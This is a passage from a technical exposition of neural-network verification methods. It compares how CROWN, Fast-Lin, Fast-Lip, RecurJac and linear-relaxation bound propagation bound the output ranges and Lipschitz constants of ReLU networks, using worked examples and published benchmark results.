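The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), keeps this upper line but allows any lower line $az$ with $0 \le a \le 1$. It sets $a = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is $a\,l^2/2$ to the left of zero plus $(1-a)\,u^2/2$ to the right. The total is linear in $a$, so one of the two extremes is always optimal.

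In the example, neuron 1 is always on, so $h_1 = z_1$. The output contains $-h_2$, so its upper limit needs the lower line for $h_2$. Fast-Lin's line has slope $2.2/2.4 = 11/12$, and substituting the first layer gives

$$2h_1 - h_2 \;\le\; 2z_1 - \tfrac{11}{12}z_2 \;=\; \tfrac{13}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{6}x_2 - \tfrac{13}{12}.$$

The largest value of this function on the square is 3.05. CROWN uses slope 1, because 2.2 exceeds 0.2, and gets $x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$, whose largest value is 3. Both methods use the same upper line for $h_2$ to compute the lower limit, and both get $-1.07$.

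The table also gives the output ranges for the earlier square, with centre $(0,0)$ and half-width 1, on which both neurons are undecided.

| Method | Centre $(2,0)$, half-width 0.4 | Centre $(0,0)$, half-width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $[-1.8,\ 3.6]$ | $[-2,\ 2]$ |
| Fast-Lin | $[-1.07,\ 3.05]$ | $[-2.83,\ 2.67]$ |
| CROWN | $[-1.07,\ 3]$ | $[-2,\ 2]$ |
| True range | $[-1,\ 3]$ | $[-2,\ 2]$ |

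On the square around the origin, Fast-Lin does worse than plain intervals. Its lower line is below zero for negative pre-activations, reaching $-0.75$ for neuron 1, while the interval lower limit for a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN avoids this here by using slope 0 for both neurons, but its slope-1 lines can also go below zero. A simple remedy is to compute both ranges and keep the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit. Tang builds a general scheme called IBP-Lin on this combination.

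Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin by certified radius, the distance from an input within which a method can prove that the prediction stays the same. CROWN's radii were 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer network for MNIST digits, and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. CROWN took about twice as long, at most 23 seconds per image on a single processor core.

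### Backward substitution in a forward order

People often describe CROWN as a backward method, which makes it easy to confuse with the backward estimate of the Jacobian. To find the range of one neuron, CROWN starts at that neuron and replaces each ReLU in the layer before it by a line, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the ReLU's coefficient. It multiplies by the weights of the layer before, replaces the next set of ReLUs, and continues until only the input is left. The result is a linear function $a^\top x + k$, whose maximum over an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ is

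$$a^\top x_0 + k + \varepsilon\,\|a\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

But the lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN needs a neuron's range before it can replace that neuron's ReLU, and it has to work through the layers in order from the input. The ranges of layer 1 need no lines. Those of layer 2 need the lines of layer 1, those of layer 3 need the lines of layers 2 and 1, and so on. Each layer requires its own substitution back to the input, so the total computation grows with the square of the depth. Zhang and colleagues give it as order $n^2m^3$ for $n$ layers of $m$ neurons. Interval propagation takes only order $nm^2$ operations because it only multiplies matrices by vectors.

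The coefficients $a$ do not bound the Jacobian either. In the example, Fast-Lin's coefficients $13/12$ and $23/6$ sum to about 4.92, while the true local constant on that square is 5. The lines bound only a function's values, so the function can be steeper than both lines while staying between them.

### Passing a radius from layer to layer

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, bound the constant itself during the forward pass. They start with a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon_0$ around an input $x_0$ and handle one layer at a time. Let $z_j$ be the pre-activation of neuron $j$ at $x_0$ and $w_j$ its row of weights. Then, for layer $i$:

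1. The pre-activation can rise to at most $u_j = z_j + \varepsilon_{i-1}\|w_j\|_2$.
2. The largest change in the neuron's output, relative to the change in its pre-activation from $z_j$, is $r_j = \dfrac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)}{u_j - z_j}$.
3. With these factors in a diagonal matrix $R_i$, the layer's local constant is at most $L_i = \|R_iW_i\|_2$.
4. The change entering the next layer is then at most $\varepsilon_i = L_i\,\varepsilon_{i-1}$.

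The product of all the $L_i$ bounds the local constant of the network. If step 1 shows that a neuron is always off, the method also deletes that neuron's column from the next weight matrix, which tightens both the limits and the norm.

The factor $r_j$ is 1 if the neuron is on at the centre, 0 if it can never turn on, and between 0 and 1 if it is off at the centre but can turn on. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is $-1$ at the centre and can rise to 0.5, then $r_j = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3$, because the first two thirds of the rise have no effect on the neuron's output.

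This method scales to much larger networks than most. One run on AlexNet took 16 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The earlier method, from Avant and Morgansen's *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020), sums matrix norms over a series of nested regions and took 72 minutes on the same type of card. For small perturbations of the AlexNet image, the newer bound is far below the product bound, and it rises toward the product bound as the radius grows. Avant and Morgansen report certified distances orders of magnitude larger than those from the product bound. On their smaller networks, the certified distance was about 100 times as large for MNIST (0.052 instead of 0.00051) and 11 times as large for CIFAR-10. All these figures come from a single image per network.

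They also ran SeqLip on AlexNet and obtained 174 million, but they do not explain why this differs from the 5.45 million that Scaman and Virmaux had reported. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, may contribute to the difference. Where the windows overlap, one input can appear in several outputs, so the layer's constant exceeds 1. AlexNet's windows are three pixels wide and two apart, which gives a constant of 2 per pooling layer.

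#### A constant measured from the centre

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that the method's definition of the local constant does not cover the whole region. It compares $f(x)$ only with $f(x_0)$, whereas the usual local constant compares every pair of points. The neuron with $r_j = 1/3$ has slope 1 once it is on, so its outputs at two points beyond its threshold can differ by more than a third of the distance between those points.

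The difference matters in the small network. At the center of the Euclidean ball of radius 1 around the origin, both pre-activations are $-1$. Within the ball they can rise to $\sqrt2 - 1$ and $\sqrt5 - 1$, so the factors are about 0.29 and 0.55, and the first layer's constant is at most 1.24. Multiplying by the last layer's constant, $\sqrt5$, gives a bound of 2.78. But at $(0.6, 0.6)$, which is inside the ball, neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, and the gradient $(2, 2)$ has length 2.83. The bound therefore holds for changes measured from the origin but is not a Lipschitz constant for the ball.

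A certificate around one input only needs a constant measured from that input. An error budget usually has to hold at every input in the region, which requires a constant that covers arbitrary pairs of inputs. A coarser bound in the 2020 paper sets $r_j$ to 1 for every neuron that can turn on and to 0 for the rest. Avant and Morgansen prove a lemma in that paper that covers any two points in the region, so the coarser bound also bounds the usual local constant.

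### Why ranges widen

Intervals widen with depth because they ignore cancellation between neurons. Let every layer have the weights

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and biases large enough to keep all neurons on. Applying $W$ twice restores the original vector, so after ten layers the true radius is the same as at the input. Interval propagation multiplies the radius by $\sqrt2$ at every layer and ends up 32 times too wide. Wider layers make this worse. In the random networks discussed earlier, the absolute weights in a row of 100 add up to about 11. Even if every range is centred on zero, so that the ReLU halves its radius, the intervals grow more than fivefold per layer.

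The error in linear relaxations comes from undecided neurons, so the relaxations are exact in the ten-layer example, which has none. Fast-Lin's two lines are a distance $|l|u/(u-l)$ apart, which is half the radius for a range centred on zero. This gap, multiplied by the neuron's coefficient, adds to the width of later ranges. Wider ranges increase the gaps in the next layer and leave more neurons undecided. Enlarging the input region starts the same process in the first layer, where the radii are proportional to $\varepsilon$.

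Avant and Morgansen expect their method to become overly conservative in deeper networks too. It passes only a single radius from each layer to the next, so the bound for each layer has to cover changes of that size in any direction, including directions the previous layers cannot produce.

Certified radii measure the effect indirectly. Weng and colleagues applied Fast-Lin to MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and compared the average $\ell_\infty$ radius it certified with the size of the smallest change an attack needed to alter the prediction.

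| Layers | Fast-Lin radius | Smallest attack found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 |

The smallest changes that the attacks find stay about the same size as depth increases, while the certified radius falls by almost three quarters. Some of this gap may arise because the attacks missed smaller changes. But the ratio of the true distance to the certified radius also rose with depth on small networks with 20 neurons per layer, where an exact solver could find the true distance. It was 2.5 with two layers and 3.0 with three.

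### Tighter ranges

Choosing better lines helps only a little. Instead of one lower line per neuron, a linear program can use $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$ together and find the best limits they allow. On the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues found that solving these programs for every neuron raised the certified radius only from 0.0309 to 0.0319, while the exact value was 0.0777. Most of the looseness remains because the relaxation still treats each neuron separately. Tang describes similar findings by other researchers, and proposals to relax several neurons jointly.

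Another way is to split an undecided neuron into two cases, on and off, and bound each case. In the example around $(2, 0)$, if neuron 2 is on, the output is $x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$, which has range $[-1, 3]$. If it is off, the output is $2z_1$, which lies between 0.4 and 3.6 on the square. CROWN's upper limit of 3 holds in both cases, so the combined range is $[-1, 3]$, which is exact. Shi and colleagues use such splits, a form of branch and bound, to tighten their Lipschitz bounds when time allows. Splitting $k$ neurons can produce up to $2^k$ cases, so in a large network they can split only a few and must choose those that seem likely to lower the bound most.

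## How does a backward pass bound the sensitivity to each layer?

Once the forward pass has shown which neurons are undecided, a backward pass can bound the sensitivity matrices. It follows the recurrence $S_{i-1} = S_i D_i W_i$, with limits in place of the numbers that vary with the input. The simplest version stores a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ for every entry of $S_i$:

1. Start at the last hidden layer with $S_{n-1} = W_n$. This matrix contains no switches, so both limits equal the weights and the bound is exact.
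2. Multiply by the switch matrix $D_i$. Column $j$ of $S_i$ belongs to neuron $j$ of layer $i$. Keep the column if the neuron is always on, and set it to zero if the neuron is always off. If the neuron is undecided, widen the limits of each entry in the column to include zero, from $[L, U]$ to $[\min(L,0), \max(U,0)]$.
3. Multiply by $W_i$. Each new entry is a sum of old entries times weights. For its upper limit, use $U$ where the weight is positive and $L$ where it is negative. For its lower limit, do the reverse.
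4. The result bounds $S_{i-1}$. Return to step 2 with layer $i-1$, and stop after reaching $S_0$.

The single number for a layer is the norm of the matrix whose entries are the larger of $|L|$ and $|U|$ at each position.

A single backward pass bounds the sensitivity to every hidden layer as well as to the input, because each intermediate matrix is a usable bound. The bound on $S_i$ limits how far a disturbance to the outputs of hidden layer $i$ can move the network's output, and its column $j$ gives the limit for a disturbance to neuron $j$ alone.

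The bounds on hidden layers rely on pre-activation ranges calculated without rounding error. If rounding shifts the outputs of layer $i$, a later pre-activation can leave its range, and a neuron treated as always off might turn on. The bound on $S_i$ applies to such shifts only if the ranges of the later layers allow for them.

### A network with two hidden layers

The small network used so far has only one hidden layer, so its backward pass ends after one step. Take instead one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, two hidden layers of two neurons, and one output, with

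$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_3 = 0.$$

Interval propagation gives the ranges $[-1, 1]$ and $[-0.5, 1.5]$ in the first hidden layer, so both neurons are undecided. In the second hidden layer the ranges are $[-2.5, 2.5]$ and $[1, 3.5]$, so the first neuron is undecided and the second is always on.

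The backward pass starts from $S_2 = (1, 1)$. Write $d$ for the slope of the undecided neuron in the second layer. Multiplying by the switches gives $(d, 1)$, and multiplying by $W_2$ gives

$$S_1 = (2d - 1,\; 1 - 2d).$$

Both entries lie in $[-1, 1]$. The first-layer neurons are undecided, but this doesn't change the limits because they already include zero. Multiplying by $W_1$ adds the two entries, so $S_0$ lies in $[-2, 2]$ and the bound is 2.

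The true constant is 1. The output has slope $-1$ for $x$ between $-0.5$ and $-0.25$, slope $1$ between $-0.25$ and $0$, and slope $0$ elsewhere. For the sum to reach 2, both entries of $S_1$ would have to equal 1. The separate limits allow this, even though the entries always have opposite signs.

### Fast-Lip

Weng and colleagues introduced this kind of entry-wise bound for ReLU networks as Fast-Lip, in the same paper as Fast-Lin. Finding the switch setting that maximises the norm of the whole gradient is hard, but with one hidden layer the worst setting for a single entry is easy to find. Each entry is then a sum over neurons of the product of an outgoing and an incoming weight. The always-on neurons contribute a fixed amount. Adding the positive terms from the undecided neurons to this amount gives the upper limit, and adding the negative terms instead gives the lower limit. For the earlier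 one-hidden-layer network, this gives the interval bound of 6. For deeper networks, Fast-Lip applies the same step repeatedly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of verification methods, describes Fast-Lip as interval arithmetic combined with the chain rule.

The derivation by Weng and colleagues multiplies from the input side. It first bounds $W_2D_1W_1$, the Jacobian of the second layer's pre-activations with respect to the input, and then extends the bound to include $D_2$ and $W_3$. They point out that multiplying from the output side takes less computation, because the matrix carried from step to step then has one row per output instead of one column per input. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, this matrix is about 78 times smaller. A certificate for one pair of classes needs only one row, the difference between the two classes' rows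 in the last weight matrix.

The order also matters because only starting from the output produces bounds on the $S_i$. Starting from the input gives the sensitivity of each layer to the input, which doesn't show how an error inside the network affects the output. The two orders can give different bounds on $S_0$. In the example, starting from the input gives $[-2, 2]$ and $[-1, 1]$ for the two neurons of the second layer, and adding these gives a bound of 3 instead of 2. In other networks, starting from the input gives the smaller bound.

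Bounding each gradient entry separately loses more in some norms than in others. For the $\ell_1$ norm on the input and a single output, the norm of the gradient is its largest entry in absolute value, so with one hidden layer and freely chosen switches, bounding the entries separately does not loosen the bound. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the gradient norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and their separate maxima may require contradictory switch settings. This probably explains why, on a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, Fast-Lip certified a larger average $\ell_1$ radius than Fast-Lin (5.10 compared with 3.88) but a smaller $\ell_\infty$ radius (0.0251 compared with 0.0308). Fast-Lip's $\ell_\infty$ radius was still almost ten times the 0.0026 from the product bound, and the method took about 0.2 seconds per image.

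### RecurJac

Fast-Lip forgets that several entries of $S_i$ may depend on the same switch in a later layer. To see the effect in isolation, change the second row of $W_2$ in the example from $(-1, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$. The same neurons are undecided as before, and

$$S_1 = (3 + 2d,\; 3 - 2d).$$

The entries lie in $[3, 5]$ and $[1, 3]$. Fast-Lip adds the upper limits and gets 8. But the first entry is 5 only when $d = 1$ and the second is 3 only when $d = 0$, and their sum is 6 for every $d$. The true constant is also 6, because whenever $x$ is positive, $d = 0$ and the other three neurons are on.

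Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, recover such dependence wherever the sign of an entry is known. The entry of $S_0$ that belongs to input $k$ is

$$(S_0)_k = \sum_r (S_1)_r\, d_r\, (W_1)_{rk},$$

where $d_r$ is the slope of neuron $r$ in the first hidden layer. Suppose that $(S_1)_r$ is never negative and that neuron $r$ is undecided. For the upper limit, the best choice of $d_r$ is then 1 if the weight $(W_1)_{rk}$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, whatever the exact size of $(S_1)_r$. If $(S_1)_r$ is never positive, the choice is reversed. Either way, the slope is no longer uncertain.

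Once these slopes are fixed, the matrices on either side of them can merge. The product $W_2D_1W_1$ becomes one fixed matrix $\widehat W$, and the remaining task is to bound $S_2D_2\widehat W$. This has the same form as the original problem, but with one layer fewer, so the algorithm can call itself. In the example, both entries of $S_1$ and both weights in $W_1$ are positive, so both first-layer slopes become 1 for the upper limit. The merged matrix is

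$$\widehat W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $(d, 1)\,\widehat W = 6$. The contributions of $d$ cancel before the algorithm takes any limits.

The lower limit needs its own merged matrix because its best slopes are the opposite of those for the upper limit. If an entry of $S_i$ can have either sign, no slope is best in all cases, so RecurJac uses the interval $[L, U]$ for that entry. In the first version of the example, both entries lie in $[-1, 1]$, so RecurJac gives the same bound as Fast-Lip, which is 2.

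RecurJac also tightens the bound when it takes the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If the sign of an entry of $S_0$ is known, its absolute value is either the entry itself or its negative. RecurJac adds up all such terms and bounds their sum as a single quantity, so the same switch can't be on for one input and off for another. It uses separate worst cases only for the entries whose sign is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues report that RecurJac takes at most $n$ times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network of $n$ layers. They tested it on networks of 5 to 10 layers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one randomly chosen image per data set. For small $\ell_\infty$ balls, its bounds were well below Fast-Lip's, in some cases by a factor of about 100. As the ball grows, the slopes of more neurons become uncertain. Once all of them are uncertain, the bound levels off at a value that holds globally. Even that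 value was orders of magnitude below the product bound. Besides ReLUs, the method works for any activation whose slope lies between zero and a known maximum, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

#### Backward and forward versions

Transposing the product of matrices turns the same algorithm into a forward version, which starts at the first layer and works toward the output. Zhang and colleagues expected this version to give tighter bounds, because pre-activation ranges are narrowest in the early layers and the forward version uses those first. In their runs, its final bounds were typically a little lower.

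The forward version takes much longer because it has to run once for every input instead of once for every output. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, which has nine hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, the backward version took 10.5 seconds on one processor core. A forward version took an hour, and a variant that begins after the first layer to save memory took five hours. The backward version is the natural choice for layer-by-layer estimates anyway, since it is the one that yields the $S_i$.

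### Linear relaxation of the Jacobian

RecurJac discards a Jacobian entry's dependence on other quantities when the entry's sign is uncertain. Shi and colleagues keep some of this dependence by treating the calculation of the Jacobian as a second network. The original network is a graph of operations from the input to the pre-activations. Shi and colleagues attach a second graph that starts from $W_n$, multiplies by the switches and weights of one layer after another, and ends with the norm of $S_0$. The pre-activations feed into this second graph because they determine the switches. The final value is then bounded by linear substitution, as CROWN does for an ordinary output.

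The substitution runs through the second graph in reverse. It starts with the norm of $S_0$, replaces it with a linear function of the entries of $S_0$, rewrites that function in terms of $S_1$, and continues until it reaches $S_{n-1} = W_n$, whose entries are known. The lines it uses require limits for each $S_i$, so the method first computes those limits with separate substitutions of the same kind, which again gives bounds for every layer as a by-product.

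#### The product of a sensitivity and a slope

Multiplying by the fixed weights is linear. The difficult operation is the product $sd$, where $s$ is an entry of $S_i$ with limits $[L, U]$ and $d$ is the slope of an undecided neuron. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, the product lies between $\min(s, 0)$ and $\max(s, 0)$. If $L \ge 0$, then $0 \le sd \le s$, and if $U \le 0$, then $s \le sd \le 0$. In both cases, the limits are linear in $s$, so no further approximation is necessary.

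If $L < 0 < U$, the upper limit $\max(s, 0)$ is itself a ReLU, applied to the sensitivity instead of a pre-activation. The lower limit is a ReLU turned upside down and back to front. Shi and colleagues enclose the product between two lines:

$$\frac{-L}{U - L}\,(s - U) \;\le\; sd \;\le\; \frac{U}{U - L}\,(s - L).$$

The upper line runs from 0 at $s = L$ to $U$ at $s = U$. No valid line can be lower at either end, because $d = 0$ gives 0 at $s = L$ and $d = 1$ gives $U$ at $s = U$. Any other valid line is therefore higher everywhere in between. The same reasoning applies to the lower line, which runs from $L$ to 0. So the relaxation has no parameter to tune, unlike CROWN's lower line for an undecided ReLU.

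In the first version of the example, both entries of $S_1$ have $L = -1$ and $U = 1$, so the upper line is $(s+1)/2$. Adding the lines for both entries gives

$$S_0 \;\le\; \frac{(2d - 1) + 1}{2} + \frac{(1 - 2d) + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The slope $d$ cancels, and the bound equals the true constant. The lower lines give $-1$ in the same way.

| Second row of $W_2$ | True constant | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | Linear relaxation |
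|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 3)$ | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

#### RecurJac as the interval case

RecurJac replaces the two sloping lines with two flat ones, $L \le sd \le U$. The flat lines do not depend on $s$, so the substitution stops there and cannot reach the switches of later layers. Where the sign of $s$ is known, both methods use the same limits, $0$ and $s$, and continuing the substitution is the same as RecurJac's merging of weight matrices. Shi and colleagues prove that their method returns RecurJac's limits for each $S_i$ if it uses the flat lines and the same pre-activation ranges. The area between the sloping lines is $(U-L)^2/2$, half the area between the flat ones.

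RecurJac also uses the flat lines when a neuron is always on and the sign of $s$ is uncertain, even though this case requires no approximation. The neuron's slope is 1, so $sd$ equals $s$, but RecurJac still substitutes $[L, U]$. This does not happen in the last hidden layer, where $s$ is a known weight.

The norm introduces a further difference. For an entry of $S_0$ between $L$ and $U$, Shi and colleagues bound the absolute value with the line that joins its values at the two ends. RecurJac uses the constant $\max(|L|, |U|)$ if the sign is uncertain. In the earlier network with one hidden layer, $S_0 = (2d_1 - d_2,\; 2d_1 + 2d_2)$, and the first entry lies in $[-1, 2]$. Its absolute value is at most a third of the entry plus $4/3$. The second entry is never negative, so the norm satisfies

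$$\|S_0\| \;\le\; \frac{2d_1 - d_2}{3} + \frac43 + 2d_1 + 2d_2 \;\le\; \frac{17}{3} \approx 5.67.$$

This is slightly better than the interval bound of 6.

### Branch and bound on undecided neurons

A neuron whose slope is known needs no relaxation, so Shi and colleagues tighten their bounds further by splitting undecided neurons. They keep a pool of cases, each with its own list of pre-activation ranges. In each round, they take the cases with the largest bounds, split one undecided neuron in each, and bound the new cases. The method stops when time runs out or no undecided neurons remain. The largest bound left in the pool holds for the whole region.

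Trying every split would take too long, so the method estimates how much each one would help. It multiplies the area between the two lines, $(U-L)^2/2$, by the neuron's coefficient from the substitution, and splits the neuron with the highest score. This prioritizes neurons with a wide range of sensitivities and a strong influence on the norm.

A split fixes the slope of the chosen neuron but leaves the ranges of the others unchanged. In the network with one hidden layer, the method would give 5 instead of the true 4, because it would still include the case with both neurons on. To exclude that case, it would have to recompute the range of neuron 1 under the assumption that neuron 2 is on, which would show that neuron 1 is off.

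### Comparisons on synthetic data

Shi and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on synthetic data with 16 inputs and 10 classes, and bounded the Lipschitz constant using the $\ell_\infty$ norm for both the input and the output. On a network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, Jordan and Dimakis's exact solver found a constant of 12.13. RecurJac gave a bound of 12.38 and the linear relaxation gave 12.28, both within about 2% of the exact value. With 64 neurons per hidden layer, the results depended strongly on the radius of the ball.

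| Radius | Exact | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | – | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | – | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

At the smallest radius, all three methods are exact to two decimals. The bounds separate as the ball grows and more neurons become undecided. The exact solver did not finish within 1,000 seconds for the two larger balls, so the over-estimation there is unknown.

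At radius 0.05, branch and bound stopped after 13.5 seconds, before its 60-second limit, with a bound of 15.82. If it stopped because it had split every undecided neuron, then each case has a single, exactly known Jacobian, so the remaining gap to 15.71 must come from switch settings that no input produces.

The reported product bound for this network is 33.02 at every radius, which is lower than two of the values in the last row. This is odd, because in the $\ell_\infty$ norm even the plain interval recursion cannot exceed the product. Each step multiplies the largest row sum of the bounds by at most the largest row sum of $|W_i|$. The product bound may have been computed for a slightly different quantity, or the implementations may differ slightly. The comparison among the other methods is more reliable.

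Width has a similar effect to radius. With 128 neurons per hidden layer, RecurJac's bound was 47.23 and the linear relaxation's was 35.66. A minute of branch and bound reduced the latter to 28.69.

### Comparisons on images

The MNIST test used a three-layer network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 10 outputs. The values are averages over the first 100 test images, again in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

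| Method | Average bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3,257 | under 0.01 seconds |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.22 seconds |
| Linear relaxation | 688 | 5 seconds |
| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | 397 | 52 seconds |

Linear relaxation with sloping lines lowers RecurJac's bound by 37% but takes over 20 times as long in this test, although it was faster than RecurJac on the synthetic networks. Adding branch and bound lowers the result by another 42% and takes about ten times as long as the relaxation alone. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random initialisations and got nearly the same ratios, with averages of 3,218, 1,154, 734 and 423.

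The exact over-estimation factor is unknown because the exact solver did not finish. After two minutes, its upper bound was still 14,219. But 397 is also an upper bound, so RecurJac's average must be at least 2.7 times the average true constant, and the product bound at least 8 times.

Splitting works well here because the network has only 40 hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues also tested a convolutional MNIST network with about 9,000 neurons, built from two convolutional layers of eight filters and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. The linear relaxation reduced RecurJac's bound from 12,515 to 5,473. A minute of branch and bound lowered it only to 5,459, because the method could split just a tiny fraction of the undecided neurons in that time.

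The linear relaxation was also faster on this network, taking 8 seconds compared with RecurJac's 115. RecurJac's original program doesn't support convolutions, so the network had to be rewritten with ordinary weight matrices, most of whose entries are zero. For larger networks, Shi and colleagues put RecurJac's flat lines into their own program to compare the two methods. On a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers, the flat lines gave a bound of 79,275 and the sloping lines gave 18,638, while the product bound was 1.7 million.

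All these results are for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Shi and colleagues warn that the bounds could become much looser in the Euclidean norm, because linear substitution bounds each neuron separately, which suits a norm that limits each coordinate separately. They also found it difficult to scale the method to image classifiers with tens of convolutional layers.

### Using the signs of the entries

A bound on the norm discards the signs in $S_0$, but the signs are also useful. If the lower limit of an entry is positive, the output increases with that input throughout the region. Shi and colleagues used this to test whether a model that predicts high income responds consistently to features such as age and working hours. They varied one feature over its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. They proved that the predicted score always increases with weekly working hours for 98 of 100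 people with the linear relaxation, and for 95 with RecurJac. For age, the numbers were 40 and 32. The score may still always increase when the proof fails, since the limits can be too wide to show it.

Zhang and colleagues used the signs of the Jacobian's entries to look for stationary points, where the gradient is zero. If even one entry is nonzero throughout a region, that region contains no stationary points.

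### Bounds that vary with the input

All the methods above let an undecided slope take any value between 0 and 1 at every input, although the input determines the slope. Researchers have recently tried to preserve this dependence. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds each entry of the Jacobian by linear functions of the input instead of constants.

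Their application is the safety of control systems. A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. Every state with a nonnegative value must be safe, and from each one some permitted control action must keep the value from becoming negative. Checking this involves multiplying the function's gradient by the system's equations of motion. If a neural network represents the function, the check requires bounds on the network's gradient over whole regions of states.

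Vertovec and colleagues start at the last layer, like the other backward methods, and combine the bounds for the later layers with the Jacobian of one earlier layer at a time. Each step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. They handle this with a McCormick relaxation, a standard way to enclose a product between linear functions. If $a \ge \underline a$ and $b \ge \underline b$, then $(a - \underline a)(b - \underline b) \ge 0$, and multiplying out gives

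$$ab \;\ge\; \underline a\, b + a\, \underline b - \underline a\,\underline b.$$

The upper limits of $a$ and $b$ give a second lower bound in the same way, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. To express the result in terms of the input, the method uses the lines from the forward pass to replace each later layer's pre-activations with those of the layer before it.

The relaxation of Shi and colleagues is a special case of this idea. The McCormick upper bounds on the product $sd$ are $Ud$ and $s - L + Ld$. Averaging them with weights $-L/(U-L)$ and $U/(U-L)$ cancels $d$ and gives the upper line that Shi and colleagues use. This is the tightest upper line in $s$ alone, but without $d$ it does not reflect which inputs switch the neuron on. Vertovec and colleagues keep the slope $d$ in the formula and bound it by a linear function of the neuron's pre-activation.

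For ReLU networks the advantage may be small. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, and a straight line bounds that step loosely. Any line that stays above the step is either at least 1 everywhere in the range or rises above 1 where the neuron is on. The slope of a smooth activation such as the hyperbolic tangent changes gradually, so lines can follow it more closely. Vertovec and colleagues designed their method for many activations, and they note that earlier branch-and-bound methods for neural barrier functions were limited to ReLUs.

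The method also splits regions of the state space instead of individual neurons. It divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and subdivides them further where the bounds are too loose to settle the check. Smaller regions give tighter bounds in both the forward and backward passes, and different regions can be computed in parallel. This suits control systems with a handful of state variables, but the number of simplices grows quickly with the number of inputs, so it is much less practical for a classifier with 784 input pixels.

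## Why do backward estimates get worse toward the first layers?

The backward pass starts from an exact matrix, the last layer's weights, and its bounds loosen toward the input. *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Manino, Magri and colleagues, 2023) plots this loosening layer by layer for an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The paper's method, LiGAR, prepares a network to run on encrypted data. The encryption schemes in the paper allow only additions and multiplications, so LiGAR replaces every ReLU with a polynomial. Each replacement introduces a small error, and LiGAR must estimate how strongly an error at each neuron can affect the output.

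For neuron $j$ of layer $i$, this sensitivity is the largest absolute value in column $j$ of $S_i$. LiGAR bounds the pre-activation ranges with Fast-Lin, then runs a version of Shi and colleagues' backward pass, whose intermediate results give the bounds for every layer. Manino and colleagues ran this computation on $\ell_\infty$ balls around 1,000 random training images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, using radii of 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. In each run, they also allowed every ReLU's output to be wrong by up to the radius.

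The pre-activation ranges from the forward pass are fairly tight in the first layers and loosen toward the output as Fast-Lin's errors accumulate. The sensitivity bounds from the backward pass are tight in the last few layers and loosen steadily toward the first. Both also loosen as the radius grows.

At radius 0, each ball is a single image and we know whether each ReLU is on or off, so the backward pass is ordinary backpropagation and its result is exact. All of the overestimation therefore starts at undecided neurons. Several effects then make it larger in the early layers.

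### More switches at every step

Each step toward the input adds the switches of one more layer. In a network with six hidden layers, $S_5$ depends only on the switches in layer 6, but $S_1$ depends on the switches in five layers. If 50 neurons in each layer are undecided, there are up to $2^{50}$ switch settings to consider for $S_5$ and up to $2^{250}$ for $S_1$.

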